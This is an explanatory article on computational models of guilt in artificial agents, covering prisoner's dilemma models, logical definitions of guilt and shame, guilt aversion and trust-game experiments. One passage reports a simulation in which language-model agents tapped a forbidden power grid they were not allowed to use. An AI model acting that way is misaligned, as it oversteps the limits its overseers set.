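# Guilt in artificial agents: computational models and their use in enforcing norms

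## What is guilt, and what could it mean in a machine?

Guilt is the unpleasant emotion that people have when they believe they have done wrong, usually to someone else. Researchers in computer science, economics and evolutionary theory have built versions of it into artificial agents, which are programs, robots or simulated individuals that choose their own actions. Such an agent keeps some record of its own wrongs, gives something up because of them and behaves differently afterwards. This work is of scientific interest because writing a working program requires making a vague theory precise. It is also of practical interest because groups of agents need rules, enforcing rules takes resources, and agents that hold themselves to account might need less enforcement.

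Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017), in *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, model an agent that goes through the whole sequence in a very simple form. It plays ten rounds of a game with a partner, and in each round either player can cooperate or exploit the other. In the first round, the agent exploits its partner. It gains 2 points and the partner loses 1, whereas each would have gained 1 if both had cooperated. The agent's guilt counter rises by one, which is enough to make this agent give up a fixed number of points, representing an apology or self-punishment. The counter then goes back down, and the agent cooperates in the remaining rounds.

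Suppose guilt deducts a fixed 1.1 points, one of the values that Pereira and colleagues tried. Against a partner who always cooperates, the agent finishes with 2 − 1.1 + 9 = 9.9 points. It would have earned 10 by cooperating throughout, so defecting once left it 0.1 points worse off. But an agent without guilt could have exploited the same partner in all ten rounds and finished with 20.

The two players form a small multi-agent system, a set of agents that choose their own actions and affect one another. A ban on exploiting one's partner would be a norm in that system, a rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow. The usual support for a norm is an institutional sanction, a penalty from a central body that must spend resources to monitor and punish the agents. In the ten-round game, nobody monitors or punishes anyone else, and the agent imposes a penalty on itself.

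### Guilt and its neighbours

Psychologists do not agree on what guilt is. *Definition and measurement of guilt* (2010) reviewed 23 definitions and 25 measures, and found that the measures correspond poorly even to the definitions they came from. So anyone who writes guilt into a program has to choose a definition.

Two well-known accounts of guilt differ mainly in emphasis. Tangney, Stuewig and Mashek (2007), in *Moral Emotions and Moral Behavior*, group guilt with shame and embarrassment as self-conscious emotions, which influence the link between a person's moral standards and behaviour. Ent and Baumeister (2016), in *The Functions of Guilt*, emphasise that guilt protects relationships. They say people feel guilty when they harm or neglect others, when they fail to control themselves, and when they cause resentment through no fault of their own, for example by keeping a job when colleagues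 have lost theirs. They also cite a study in which more than a hundred people wrote about an episode of guilt; 93% of the stories concerned a close relationship and only one concerned a stranger. Many artificial agents deal only with strangers, so a modeller who copies guilt from people may be applying it in a setting where people rarely report feeling it.

Shame is the emotion most easily confused with guilt. On the account that Tangney's research made standard, guilt is about an act ("I did something bad") and shame is about the whole person ("I am a bad person"). Miceli and Castelfranchi (2018), in *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*, doubt this. Someone can feel guilty for being a coward, which is a trait rather than an act, and can feel ashamed of a single defect without condemning themselves altogether. They add that many of the supporting studies are weaker evidence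 than they seem because they use a questionnaire whose items already assume the distinction between act and person. Montes Sánchez (2014), in *Intersubjectivity and interaction as crucial for understanding the moral role of shame*, also finds the boundary less clear than that research suggests.

Miceli and Castelfranchi distinguish guilt from shame by responsibility. Guilt is a judgment that one is responsible for harm, while shame is a judgment that one falls short of the self one would like to be, whether or not one can help it. People feel ashamed of being ugly, for example, but not guilty about it. This version suits a programmer better because a program can represent the claim that its own action harmed another agent, although it is much less obvious what would correspond to its ideal self. However, the model leaves out guilt without fault, like that of the worker who kept the job.

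Regret, like guilt, follows bad outcomes for which one is responsible. Marcel Zeelenberg and Seger Breugelmans, psychologists at Tilburg University, have studied how far harm to other people separates the two. A gambler who loses savings has reason for regret, and also for guilt if the savings were his sister's rather than his own.

Guilt also differs from fear of punishment, and this is the difference that matters most for enforcing norms. Miceli and Castelfranchi argue that guilt requires the wrongdoer to share the standard he has broken. Someone condemned by a standard he rejects may feel afraid or resentful, but not guilty. This suggests testing a program by removing the monitor and the fine. An agent that was only weighing the odds of a fine will then break the rule whenever it benefits from doing so, while an agent with guilt still has a reason to comply.

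*Guilty feelings, targeted actions* reports five experiments in which guilt made participants more generous only toward people they had wronged, and only when those people could notice the gesture. The experiments studied how people make amends, so they leave open whether guilt stops people from doing wrong in the first place when nobody is looking. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that an accurate copy of human guilt would work well in a machine when nobody is observing it.

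### Before the act and after it

Guilt can affect behaviour before or after an act. Before acting, people weigh how bad they would feel afterwards, and this anticipated guilt acts as a deterrent. Guilt after the act prompts apology, repair or self-punishment. The two are connected, because remembering past guilt helps make the next temptation weaker. Ent and Baumeister consider anticipated guilt more useful because it prevents the damage.

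Anticipated guilt can differ from the guilt a person later feels. In their own study, unpublished when they described it, Ent and Baumeister asked people how guilty they would feel if they missed their personal goals over the coming weeks, then asked again three weeks later. Participants had consistently overestimated their guilt. Ent and Baumeister considered the overestimate useful because it pushes people to meet their goals. In an artificial agent, the penalty it expects from guilt and the penalty guilt actually imposes are separate settings.

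The effects after the act are more mixed. O’Connor (2016), in *Guilt, Games, and Evolution*, lists apology, gifts, acceptance of punishment and self-punishment among the things guilty people do, and notes that others often punish them less when they show remorse. But guilty people also try to ease their guilt with less effort, by denying that they meant it, playing down the harm or deciding that the victim deserved it. Among people who wrote about a time they felt guilty, about 40% mentioned having learned a lesson and just over 20% mentioned changing their behaviour. Some may have changed without mentioning it, but the figures hardly suggest that guilt reforms people automatically. The agent in the ten-round game reforms every time because its designers made reform part of its strategy.

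Guilt can also work against a rule. Ent and Baumeister had participants roll a die, while the experimenter was out of the room, to decide whether another person would watch videos or proofread a page of statistics. Participants prone to guilt reported rolls that assigned the videos more often than chance would predict, so at least some of them had apparently lied to spare a stranger boredom. Such a lie is kind, but it still breaks the rules. A designer who wants guilt to support an institution's norms therefore has to make sure that the agent feels guilty about the right things.

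### How an event becomes an emotion

To program guilt, a designer needs to specify when it arises, and designers usually turn to appraisal theory for this. An appraisal is an agent's evaluation of an event against its goals and norms, and the theory derives the emotion from that evaluation. *Shame Withdraws, Guilt Corrects*, an experimental study of people pursuing goals, explains that the same outcome can therefore produce different emotions in people who hold different beliefs about its cause.

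Computer scientists have relied heavily on the scheme that Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins set out in *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (1988). It sorts emotions by what they are reactions to. People react to events as desirable or undesirable given their goals, to actions as praiseworthy or blameworthy given their standards, and to objects as appealing or unappealing given their tastes. They feel reproach when they blame someone else for an action, and self-reproach when they blame themselves.

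Suppose a delivery robot finds another robot's charging station out of order. If a storm cut the power, the event is undesirable but no one is to blame, so the scheme produces something like pity for the other robot. If a third robot damaged the station, the scheme adds reproach. If the delivery robot did the damage itself by pushing in ahead of its turn, the result is self-reproach. In this scheme, remorse is self-reproach combined with displeasure at the outcome.

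The scheme appeals to programmers because it gives each emotion a list of conditions that a program can check. But Ortony, Clore and Collins put guilt and shame in the same group, as words for disapproval of one's own blameworthy action, so a program that follows them exactly cannot tell the two apart. To represent guilt in Miceli and Castelfranchi's sense, it must also check that the agent holds itself responsible for harm.

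### The prisoner's dilemma, and why guilt might have evolved

An appraisal settles when an agent should feel guilty. It does not explain why an agent with this disposition would do well, and guilt looks at first like a handicap. The standard setting for this question is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect, that is, to exploit the other. These are the payoffs that Pereira and colleagues use, with the agent's points first and its partner's second:

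| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Agent defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each payoff has a conventional letter. The temptation to defect against a cooperator is T = 2, the reward for mutual cooperation is R = 1, the punishment for mutual defection is P = 0, and the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector is S = −1.

In a single round, an agent scores one point more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever its partner does. It gets 2 rather than 1 if the partner cooperates, and 0 rather than −1 if the partner defects. The same is true for the partner, so both defect and get 0, although they would get 1 each if both cooperated. O'Connor uses payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which is the same game with one point added to every payoff.

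In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play repeatedly, so each can answer defection with defection. A player who defects for a short-term gain may then lose more points than they gain. If the players take turns exploiting each other, each averages half a point per round (2 and −1 over two rounds), less than the 1 point they would each get from steady cooperation.

The biologist Robert Trivers (1971) conjectured that guilt evolved because it makes cheating less attractive: the cheat gains materially and suffers emotionally, and the suffering leads him to cooperate. The payoffs show how much suffering this takes. If guilt takes more than 1 point off every defection, cooperation becomes the better choice against either kind of partner. With a cost of 1.1, defecting against a cooperator is worth 0.9 instead of 2, and defecting against a defector is worth −1.1 instead of 0.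 The economist Robert Frank, in *Passions within Reason* (1988), observed that the tendency runs deep enough to stop people cheating partners they are unlikely to meet again. (He also thought that emotions which are hard to fake let honest people recognise one another.)

Both are conjectures about biological evolution. Pereira and colleagues point out that guilt could equally have arisen under cultural pressure, as a way to get people to cooperate, and that in 2017 nobody had yet tested the evolutionary idea with a detailed model. Another difficulty is that an agent whose guilt keeps it cooperating scores −1 in every round against a partner without guilt, while the partner scores 2, so guilt should disappear if successful strategies spread.

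O'Connor argues that whether guilt benefits the individual who has it depends on how others behave. Where others return favours and punish cheats, guilt benefits her by keeping her out of trouble and in good standing. A hunter who would feel bad about keeping all the meat shares it, and receives meat when her own hunt fails. This rescues the conjecture for human groups, but it is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to replace punishment with guilt, because on O'Connor's account punishment is one of the things that make guilt worth having.

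### Functional guilt and four ways to build it

O'Connor models the behaviours that go with guilt rather than the emotion itself, and assumes that whatever favours the behaviours also favours the emotion. Most work on artificial agents takes a similar approach. Pereira, Han and colleagues, in *Guilt for Non-Humans*, argue that guilt does not need a human-like body to be useful in a population where cooperation is worth having. They mean functional guilt, an internal state that responds to the agent's own wrongdoing, imposes some penalty on the agent and prompts repair, whether or not the agent feels anything.

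The definition focuses on what an agent does, which is helpful with agents that talk. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) describes a simulation in which language-model agents, built on the same kind of model as chatbots, share a battery and can also tap a forbidden power grid. Some had a simulated hormone system whose "cortisol" stood for guilt. After tapping the grid, one of these wrote that it felt immense guilt and invited the others to a discussion instead of tapping again. Another tried to send power to another agent but failed because it was in the wrong place. Agents without the hormone system showed no intention to make amends. The statements of guilt are weak evidence, since both agents referred to their cortisol levels and a language model can easily write what a guilty character would say. The changed behaviour is better evidence, although the attempted power transfer helped nobody.

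Researchers have built functional guilt into agents in four main ways. In logical models, an agent counts as guilty when it holds certain beliefs about its own action, the harm and the norm. Of the four approaches, this one gives the most detail about what guilt is and the least about what an agent loses by being guilty.

Economists model guilt as a penalty in the utility function, the formula that scores outcomes for the agent. The agent subtracts the penalty before it chooses, so this is almost purely anticipated guilt. The size of the penalty determines how strongly guilt affects the choice. Designers of learning agents typically try a range of sizes for social terms like this one, while *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026) takes the size from data on people.

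Guilt can also be a step in an agent's reasoning about norms. The agent recognises that a norm applies, works out what it would gain and how guilty it would feel if it broke the norm, and decides whether to obey. If it breaks the norm, guilt can prompt it to make amends.

Evolutionary models treat guilt as a strategy that competes with others in a simulated population. The agent in the ten-round game follows such a strategy. It defects, incurs a penalty and then reforms without deliberating, and its strategy spreads or dies out depending on how many points it earns.

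## What must an agent believe to count as guilty?

In logical models, guilt is a conclusion that an agent can derive from its beliefs. These models suit BDI agents, which are programs that store their beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly and reason from them to decide what to do. To derive guilt, an agent has to represent what it did, whether the result was wrong, and what it could have done instead, which is the hardest of the three to represent.

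Logicians represent beliefs and actions with operators, symbols that turn one statement into another. A belief operator turns "the corridor is blocked" into "the robot believes that the corridor is blocked". Logicians define the operators using a set of possible situations. An agent believes a statement if it is true in every situation the agent considers possible. Action operators link a situation to the ones that can follow it. One kind means that a result is certain to follow an action, and another means that it might. A past operator refers to the situation before the latest action.

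### Guilt, shame and the action not taken

Turrini, Meyer and Castelfranchi (2009), in *Coping with shame and sense of guilt*, combine these operators with the idea that people take their standards from "Significant Others", the people whose judgment they care about. On their definition, an agent *i* feels guilty towards another agent *j* about an action *a* if *i* believes all of the following:

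- *j* is one of its Significant Others.
- The present situation is a violation for *j*, meaning that it is bad by *j*'s standards.
- *i* has just done *a*.
- Just before that, *i* could have done something other than *a*, and the violation might then not have happened.

In symbols, with B for belief, V for violation, P for "just before the latest action" and ⟨ ⟩ for "might":

Bᵢ(Sigᵢⱼ ∧ Vⱼ ∧ DONEᵢ(a) ∧ P⟨i: not a⟩¬Vⱼ) → guilty(i, a, j)

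The condition for shame differs only in its last part, where the agent believes that the violation was certain to follow whatever else it had done. Turrini and colleagues borrow an image from the psychologist Maria Miceli, in which the guilty person sees herself as a sharp knife and the ashamed person as a dull one.

Turrini and colleagues conclude that an agent with consistent beliefs cannot be both guilty and ashamed about the same action towards the same person, because it would have to believe both that it had a way out and that it had none. It can still be guilty towards one person and ashamed before another. In their running example, they take Bill Clinton to have felt guilty towards his family for an affair he could have avoided, and ashamed before the American public because, after lying to them, he could do nothing to recover his integrity. Miceli and Castelfranchi later allowed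 more generally that shame and guilt can coexist or turn into each other.

The shame condition is broad because it refers to the lack of an alternative but not to a defect or an ideal self. A robot trapped in someone's way by a jammed door would therefore count as ashamed, although a person in that position would more likely be annoyed.

### Coping without repair

People often relieve guilt without putting anything right, and Turrini and colleagues give their agents ways to do the same. An agent can "welcome" another as a Significant Other, after which anything that is a violation for the newcomer is also a violation for the agent. It can also "eliminate" a Significant Other, which means it stops treating that agent as an authority. Replacing one authority with another is an elimination followed by a welcome. These operations change nothing else, so a corridor that was blocked before an elimination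 is still blocked after it. One elimination may not be enough to make the situation acceptable, because in a group of *n* agents the situation may violate the standards of as many as *n* − 1 others.

How an agent copes depends on its personality type. An agent with high self-esteem disputes the standard. After deliberating, it either can eliminate the person it wronged or is convinced that the situation was not a violation ("It was not that bad"). An agent with low self-esteem accepts the standard but excuses itself by coming to believe that it could not have avoided the violation.

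The excuse replaces the last condition for guilt with the last condition for shame, so the agent stops being guilty and becomes ashamed. An ashamed agent with low self-esteem copes by dropping the belief that it was incapable, which brings it most of the way back to guilt. Turrini and colleagues note that a change of belief about responsibility can turn one emotion into the other, but they do not discuss whether their rules could make an agent alternate between the two.

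Turrini and colleagues also describe guilty agents as wanting to repair the damage and make up for it, but their coping formulas contain only the eliminations and the changes of belief, with no act of repair. This is a fair picture of some human behaviour. It would be a serious defect in a robot that is supposed to follow a norm, because the robot could get rid of its guilt by ceasing to care about whoever it had harmed. Turrini and colleagues leave for future work which agents can perform these mental actions, and a designer would need to know this before using the model.

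### Guilt as a failed ideal

In *The face of emotions*, Guiraud, Longin and colleagues (2011) wanted a logic in which agents could thank, reproach and apologise to one another. Their work was part of a project at IRIT, a computer science institute in Toulouse. The project's first aim was to define complex emotions unambiguously enough for an agent to reason with them.

Their agents judge themselves by their own ideals rather than by the standards of Significant Others. An ideal is a state of affairs the agent demands of itself. It may begin as a social norm. For example, someone who believes that Italians must pay taxes and thinks of himself as Italian comes to demand it of himself.

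They then define responsibility. An agent is responsible for an outcome φ if φ is true and, given what the other agents have done, the agent could have ensured that φ was false. With Cd for "could have ensured", the definitions are:

Respᵢ φ = φ ∧ Cdᵢ ¬φ

Guiltᵢ φ = Idealᵢ ¬φ ∧ Belᵢ Respᵢ φ

An agent counts as guilty about a state of affairs φ when φ conflicts with its ideals and it believes it could have prevented φ. If φ conflicts with its goals rather than its ideals, the same belief produces regret. If φ conflicts with its ideals but the agent holds somebody else responsible, it feels reproach.

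Guiraud and colleagues illustrate regret with a driver who parks illegally and gets a 100-euro fine. He regrets the fine because he wanted to avoid it and believes he could have by parking elsewhere. He feels guilty about the parking only if he also has an ideal against parking illegally. Without the fine he would have nothing to regret, but any guilt about the parking would remain, which makes the difference between guilt and fear of punishment precise.

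Apology requires less than guilt in this logic. An agent apologises by expressing sadness that the other did not get what it wanted, together with a belief in its own responsibility. The definition does not include an ideal, so an agent can apologise sincerely without having broken any standard of its own.

Both definitions depend on what the agent believes about its alternatives, but neither specifies when the agent must believe it. *A logical analysis of responsibility attribution* (Lorini, Longin and Mayor, 2014) distinguishes what an agent knows before it chooses, what it knows after choosing but before it learns what the others chose, and what it knows once all the choices are public. The paper builds on STIT, the logic of "seeing to it that", which describes agents by the outcomes their choices secure. It treats guilt as one of several emotions that depend on whom an agent holds responsible.

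### The blocked corridor

Suppose a hospital delivery robot stops in a narrow corridor, and a porter cannot get a bed past it. The porter is one of the robot's Significant Others, and one of the robot's own ideals is that the corridor stay clear. The robot might have stopped there in any of three ways.

A hospital robot that blocked a porter's way might have done so knowingly, if it saw the porter coming and knew that a waiting bay beside the door was free, but stopped in the corridor to save time. It might have had no choice, because the door ahead jammed and a trolley closed in behind, so every available command left it in the way. Or it may not have known that the hospital had moved the waiting bay overnight from the left of the door to the right. Nobody had updated the robot's map, so it stopped where the bay used to be.

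| How the robot came to block the corridor | Turrini and colleagues | Guiraud and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly | Guilt | Guilt |
| Unavoidably | Shame | Disapproval, but no guilt |
| Unknowingly, before it finds out | Neither guilt nor shame | No guilt |
| Unknowingly, after it finds out | Guilt, if the definition can look back far enough | Guilt |

The trapped robot is not guilty on either definition because it believes it had no alternative. Guiraud and colleagues still count it as disapproving of the outcome, since it believes the corridor is blocked and has an ideal against that. These verdicts depend on what the robot believes, even when those beliefs are false. For example, a trapped robot would count as guilty if it wrongly thought it could have reversed.

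As long as the robot with the old map does not know that it is in the way, it lacks the belief that anything is wrong. If the porter then tells it about the new bay, it comes to believe that it blocked the corridor and that stopping on the right would have kept the way clear. For Guiraud and colleagues this is enough for guilt, which fits their example of someone who feels guilty after accidentally killing a person with a gun. The formula of Turrini and colleagues has a technical obstacle here, because its past operators reach back over only one action. Once the robot has done anything else, or somebody has told it something, stopping in the corridor is no longer the action it has just done. A definition for practical use would need operators that reach back further.

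Under a stricter test, the robot would not count as guilty, because it could not have known how to prevent the blockage. *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018) requires that a group knew how to prevent an outcome, not just that it could have. The robot could have kept the corridor clear by stopping on the right, but it did not know this. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) offers another test, in which an agent has no excuse if another strategy dominates its own, meaning that the other strategy avoids the outcome at least as well in every circumstance and better in some. Stopping on the right would have worked today but would have blocked the corridor yesterday, so it does not dominate stopping on the left, and the robot has an excuse.

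Under a lenient definition, the robot counts as guilty after an honest mistake, which could prompt it to apologise and ask for a new map. Under a strict definition it does not, so its designer would need another way to get the map updated. The strict definition also has a loophole, because a robot that avoided learning about the new bay would never become guilty.

Neither of the two main definitions distinguishes a deliberate wrong from an accidental one once the agent knows the facts. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) refines an older division of responsibility into three kinds, which are roughly causing an outcome (causal), causing it knowingly (informational) and causing it on purpose (motivational). People usually think a deliberate wrong deserves more guilt than an accident. To reflect that, a program would have to record what the agent knew and intended at the time,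 as well as what it believes afterwards.

### What the definitions gain and what they lack

With one of these logics, a programmer can see why an agent does or doesn't count as guilty. If the trapped robot is not guilty, the programmer can identify the missing belief, which is that the robot could have kept the corridor clear. Guiraud and colleagues also prove that their axioms yield every formula that is valid in their models and no others, so every true general claim about their version of guilt has a proof. One such theorem is that an agent that expresses guilt about an outcome also expresses disapproval of it.

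These definitions can be applied only if somebody can read the agent's beliefs. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that it is straightforward to tell what a BDI agent intended, but much harder with agents trained by machine learning, whose intentions are not explicit in the model. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) states that checking properties of this kind in newer AI agents requires access to their explicit knowledge and intentions. For most agents trained from data, the definitions therefore describe what guilt would be but don't provide a way to detect it.

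Another limitation is that guilt is simply true or false in both models. Guiraud and colleagues set its intensity aside on purpose. Lorini (2017), in *A Formal Theory of Moral Agents*, later supplied a measure. He gives each outcome a degree of ideality and each agent a degree of sensitivity to the norm, and defines guilt as:

sensitivity × (ideality of the best outcome the agent could have reached − ideality of the actual outcome)

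The best outcome is the best one the agent could have reached given what the others did. Suppose a clear corridor has an ideality of 10, a blocked one has 4, and the robot's sensitivity is 2. The robot that knowingly blocks the corridor has 2 × (10 − 4) = 12 units of guilt. The trapped robot could not have done better than 4, so it has 2 × (4 − 4) = 0. The robot with the old map also has 12, because the formula doesn't include beliefs. Lorini's formula therefore measures the intensity of guilt but drops the condition that the agent believes itself responsible.

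The definitions also leave out learning. Turrini and colleagues mention that regret can mark a situation for future reference, but none of their formulas makes a guilty agent less likely to repeat the act. Both definitions also apply only after the act, whereas an agent must work out beforehand what it would be responsible for if anticipated guilt is to deter it. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* treats the responsibility an agent could incur by making a certain choice as a separate problem.

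Turrini et al. and Guiraud et al. support their models with theorems and worked examples, not with simulations or experiments. The theorems establish what follows from the definitions, but they aren't evidence that an agent would behave better with guilt than without it. That evidence has to come from work on agent architectures that act on such definitions.

### Survivors and groups

Survivor guilt is a counterexample to both definitions. Someone who lives through a disaster may feel guilty towards those who died while fully accepting that he could not have saved them, so he lacks the belief that the definitions require. Under the formula of Turrini and colleagues, he may even count as ashamed, since he believes that the others would have died whatever he had done.

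One reply is that the survivor does, at some level, believe he could have prevented the deaths. This fits the definitions, which require only the belief and not its truth. Another reply is that he feels something close to guilt rather than guilt itself. *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing* describes and rejects both replies in a related debate about people who feel guilty for harm they caused without being at fault. Those cases are easier for Guiraud and colleagues to explain than the guilt of a survivor who played no causal part in the deaths. A blameless driver who kills a cyclist can correctly believe that he would have prevented the death by taking another road, and their definition requires no more fault than that.

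Neither group of logicians discusses survivor guilt. Guiraud and colleagues hold that an agent must have the mental states in their definition to feel the emotion, so a single genuine case of survivor guilt would refute them. Turrini and colleagues state only that the beliefs imply guilt. Read literally, their condition allows guilt to arise in other ways too, so survivor guilt is not a counterexample. But their result that guilt and shame exclude each other requires the implication to hold in both directions, so they cannot keep that result and also allow for survivor guilt.

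A designer might still accept the narrower definition, because a robot that made amends for every harm it could not have prevented would spend time and energy without making any harm less likely.

Yang argues in *How Is Vicarious Feeling Possible?* that guilt is inseparable from personal responsibility, so feelings about harm done by one's group need a different account. If Yang is right, the logicians can leave out citizens' guilt for acts they took no part in without losing anything.

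Guilt is harder to assign when several agents cause harm together. Suppose two robots stop one behind the other in the narrow corridor, where either alone would have blocked it. Neither could have kept the corridor clear, because the other would still have blocked it, so under Guiraud and colleagues' definition neither is responsible or guilty. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where somebody has broken a rule but no individual counts as responsible. Under their even stricter test, an agent could have prevented an outcome only if it had a strategy that would have worked whatever the others did.

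Turrini and colleagues try to fill such gaps with collective guilt, which belongs to a set of agents that acted together. They want a pair to count as guilty in some cases where neither member does, as when only the two together could have avoided the harm. Their formal account of action does not quite achieve this, because "not doing *a*" covers every situation in which the agent does something else, whatever the others do at the same time. For the first robot, that includes situations in which the second robot moves away too. The corridor might then have been clear, so the first robot already meets the condition for individual guilt.

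Lorini, Longin and Mayor also analyse collective guilt, using a logic with operators for common knowledge (what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on). A designer's definition of "could have prevented it" matters more as the group grows. If it means "given what the others did", ten robots could fill the corridor without any of them counting as guilty.

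## How can guilt enter what an agent tries to maximise?

The logical definitions determine whether an agent is guilty, but they attach no penalty to guilt, so it gives the agent no reason to behave differently. Economists start with a penalty, which they subtract from the agent's utility (its score for an outcome). Two formulas for this penalty have shaped much of the work on artificial agents. One penalises an agent for having more than others, and the other for giving others less than they expected.

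### A penalty for being ahead

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, wanted to explain why people share and cooperate in some experiments and behave selfishly in others. They proposed that some people are inequity averse, meaning that they will give up money to make an outcome more equal. If agent *i* earns xᵢ and its partner *j* earns xⱼ, the agent's utility is:

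Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The first term is the agent's own earnings. The α term applies only when the partner has more, and the β term only when the agent has more. In larger groups, the agent compares itself with each of the others and averages the gaps, so the penalty doesn't automatically grow with the size of the group.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is no larger than α. They keep β between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, an agent is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to a poorer partner. At β = 1, it would throw away a dollar just to narrow the gap, which they find implausible.

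They present this as a theory of fairness. The link to guilt comes from later work. For example, *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) loosely describes the α term as envy and the β term as guilt.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 2 while its partner gets −1. The gap is 3, so the agent's utility is 2 − 3β. Cooperating would give it 1, so it cooperates if β is above one third. Against a defector, cooperating gives −1 − 3α and defecting gives 0, so it defects. The flat guilt cost of 1.1 points made cooperation the better choice against either kind of partner, so an inequity-averse agent is harder to exploit if it can predict what its partner will do.

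The β term depends on who has more, regardless of how they got it. It can therefore cover the worker who feels guilty about keeping a job when colleagues lost theirs, a case that was difficult for the logical definitions. But a thief who robs someone richer incurs no guilt penalty as long as he stays the poorer of the two, and the theft reduces his envy. Fehr and Schmidt chose not to model intentions explicitly because that would have required psychological game theory, which they considered much harder to apply.

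### A penalty for disappointing someone

Psychological game theory allows a player's utility to depend on beliefs, including beliefs about what other people believe. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, use it to define guilt aversion, a dislike of giving others less than one believes they expected. Their formula for what they call simple guilt takes three steps:

- Dⱼ = max(0, what *j* expected to earn − what *j* earned)
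- Gᵢⱼ = Dⱼ − the smallest Dⱼ that *i* could have brought about, given what the others did
- Uᵢ = mᵢ − the sum of θᵢⱼ × Gᵢⱼ over all the other players

D measures how far *j* was let down. The subtraction in G leaves only the disappointment that *i* could have avoided, which corresponds to the "could have prevented it" condition in the logical definitions. In the last line, mᵢ is *i*'s own earnings and θᵢⱼ is *i*'s sensitivity to guilt towards *j*. θ is a given parameter, with no account of where it comes from.

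An agent *i* usually doesn't know what its partner expected, so it has to act on an estimate. Battigalli and Dufwenberg point out that the formula therefore doesn't describe a utility that *i* experiences. They assume only that *i* tries to maximise the formula's expected value. This is anticipated guilt, and the model doesn't require *i* to feel bad afterwards.

Guilt aversion can support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if the players already expect it. A partner who expects mutual cooperation expects 1 point, and gets −1 if the agent defects. Defecting is then worth 2 − 2θ to the agent, where θ is its sensitivity to guilt. This is less than the 1 point it gets from cooperating if θ is above 0.5. But guilt aversion can't create the expectation of cooperation. If both players expect defection, it lets nobody down, and it remains each player's best choice however large θ is. Battigalli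 and Dufwenberg prove more generally that an outcome that is stable without guilt remains stable when guilt is added, provided that players move at the same time, nothing depends on chance and nobody chooses at random.

They also define a second kind of guilt, guilt from blame, in which a player cares about how much others think he meant to let them down. Suppose Ann and Bob can each steal from Cleo, who has $2. A lone thief gets the full $2, and Ann and Bob each have a guilt sensitivity of 1.5. Simple guilt subtracts 1.5 × 2 = 3 from a lone thief's payoff, which is more than the $2 gained, so neither steals. With guilt from blame, the amount subtracted depends on how strongly Cleo suspects the thief, and she sees only that her money has gone. If she suspects both equally, the expected amount is halved to 1.5, and stealing leaves the thief better off. So, unlike an agent with simple guilt,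 an agent with guilt from blame would still need somebody to identify wrongdoers.

### How much guilt it takes to share

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, tested guilt aversion with a trust game. Player A can opt out, which gives both players $5, or opt in and let player B decide. B can then keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die for A, who gets $12 unless the die shows a one. A's expected payoff from the roll is 5/6 × $12 = $10. If A gets nothing, the die hides B's choice, because B may have rolled a one.

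Let τ be B's estimate of how likely A thinks it is that B will roll. B then believes that A expects 10τ dollars. If B keeps the money, A gets nothing, so the disappointment is also 10τ. B's utility is 14 − 10θτ from keeping the money and 10 from rolling, so B rolls if:

14 − 10θτ < 10, which means θτ > 0.4

| B's estimate of A's trust (τ) | Guilt from keeping the money | B rolls if θ is above |
|---|---|---|
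| 1 | 10θ | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 5θ | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 2.5θ | 1.6 |

A player whose sensitivity to guilt is below 0.4 never rolls, even for a partner who trusts him completely. Above that level, his choice depends on how much he thinks his partner trusts him. Promises therefore have a purpose, because B's promise to roll makes A more trusting, which raises the guilt B would incur by keeping the money.

Under inequity aversion, A's expectations don't affect B's choice. If α and β are equal, Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts that B will roll whenever β is above 0.375. A promise doesn't change the payoffs, so it can't change B's choice either.

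### Do people behave this way?

Timothy Ketelaar and Wing Tung Au (2003) studied guilt felt after the act. In one experiment they induced guilt in people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and in another they studied guilt that arose on its own in a repeated bargaining game. Players who behaved selfishly in the first round cooperated more in the next if they felt guilty, even when that round was a week later. The results support the link between guilt and reform but don't show whether the guilty players were reacting to the inequality or to the other person's disappointment.

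Charness and Dufwenberg set out to test disappointment directly. Pairs of participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara, played the trust game once. In some sessions B could first write A a message, and in others nobody could. Afterwards, the experimenters asked each B to guess how much trust the A players had reported, and paid $5 for a good guess.

Without messages, 44% of B players chose to roll (20 of 45). When they could write to A, 67% did (28 of 42). In a version where opting out paid each player $7, messages from B raised the rate from 25% to 49%. Messages from A to B had no such effect. In all five versions of the experiment, B players who rolled gave higher guesses of how much A trusted them than B players who kept the money. In the basic game without messages, the two groups' guesses averaged 54% and 40%.

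Promises had the strongest association with sharing. Of the B players who promised to roll, 79% did so, compared with 33% of those who could have promised but didn't. However, the average guess about A's trust differed much less, at 63% after a promise and 55% without one. In the formula, this difference lowers the sensitivity needed for rolling from 0.73 to 0.63. For guilt aversion alone to explain the result, almost half of the participants would need a sensitivity in that narrow range. Averages can hide larger individual changes, and people who already meant to share may have been more likely to promise. Even so, beliefs seem to have changed too little to account for all of the behaviour.

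The decision to share may also cause the belief about trust, because a generous person may assume that others can tell he is generous. *Testing Guilt Aversion* (Ellingsen, Johannesson, Tjøtta and Torsvik, 2010) addressed this by asking recipients what they expected and giving their answers to the people who would decide. It found almost no relation between these expectations and generosity.

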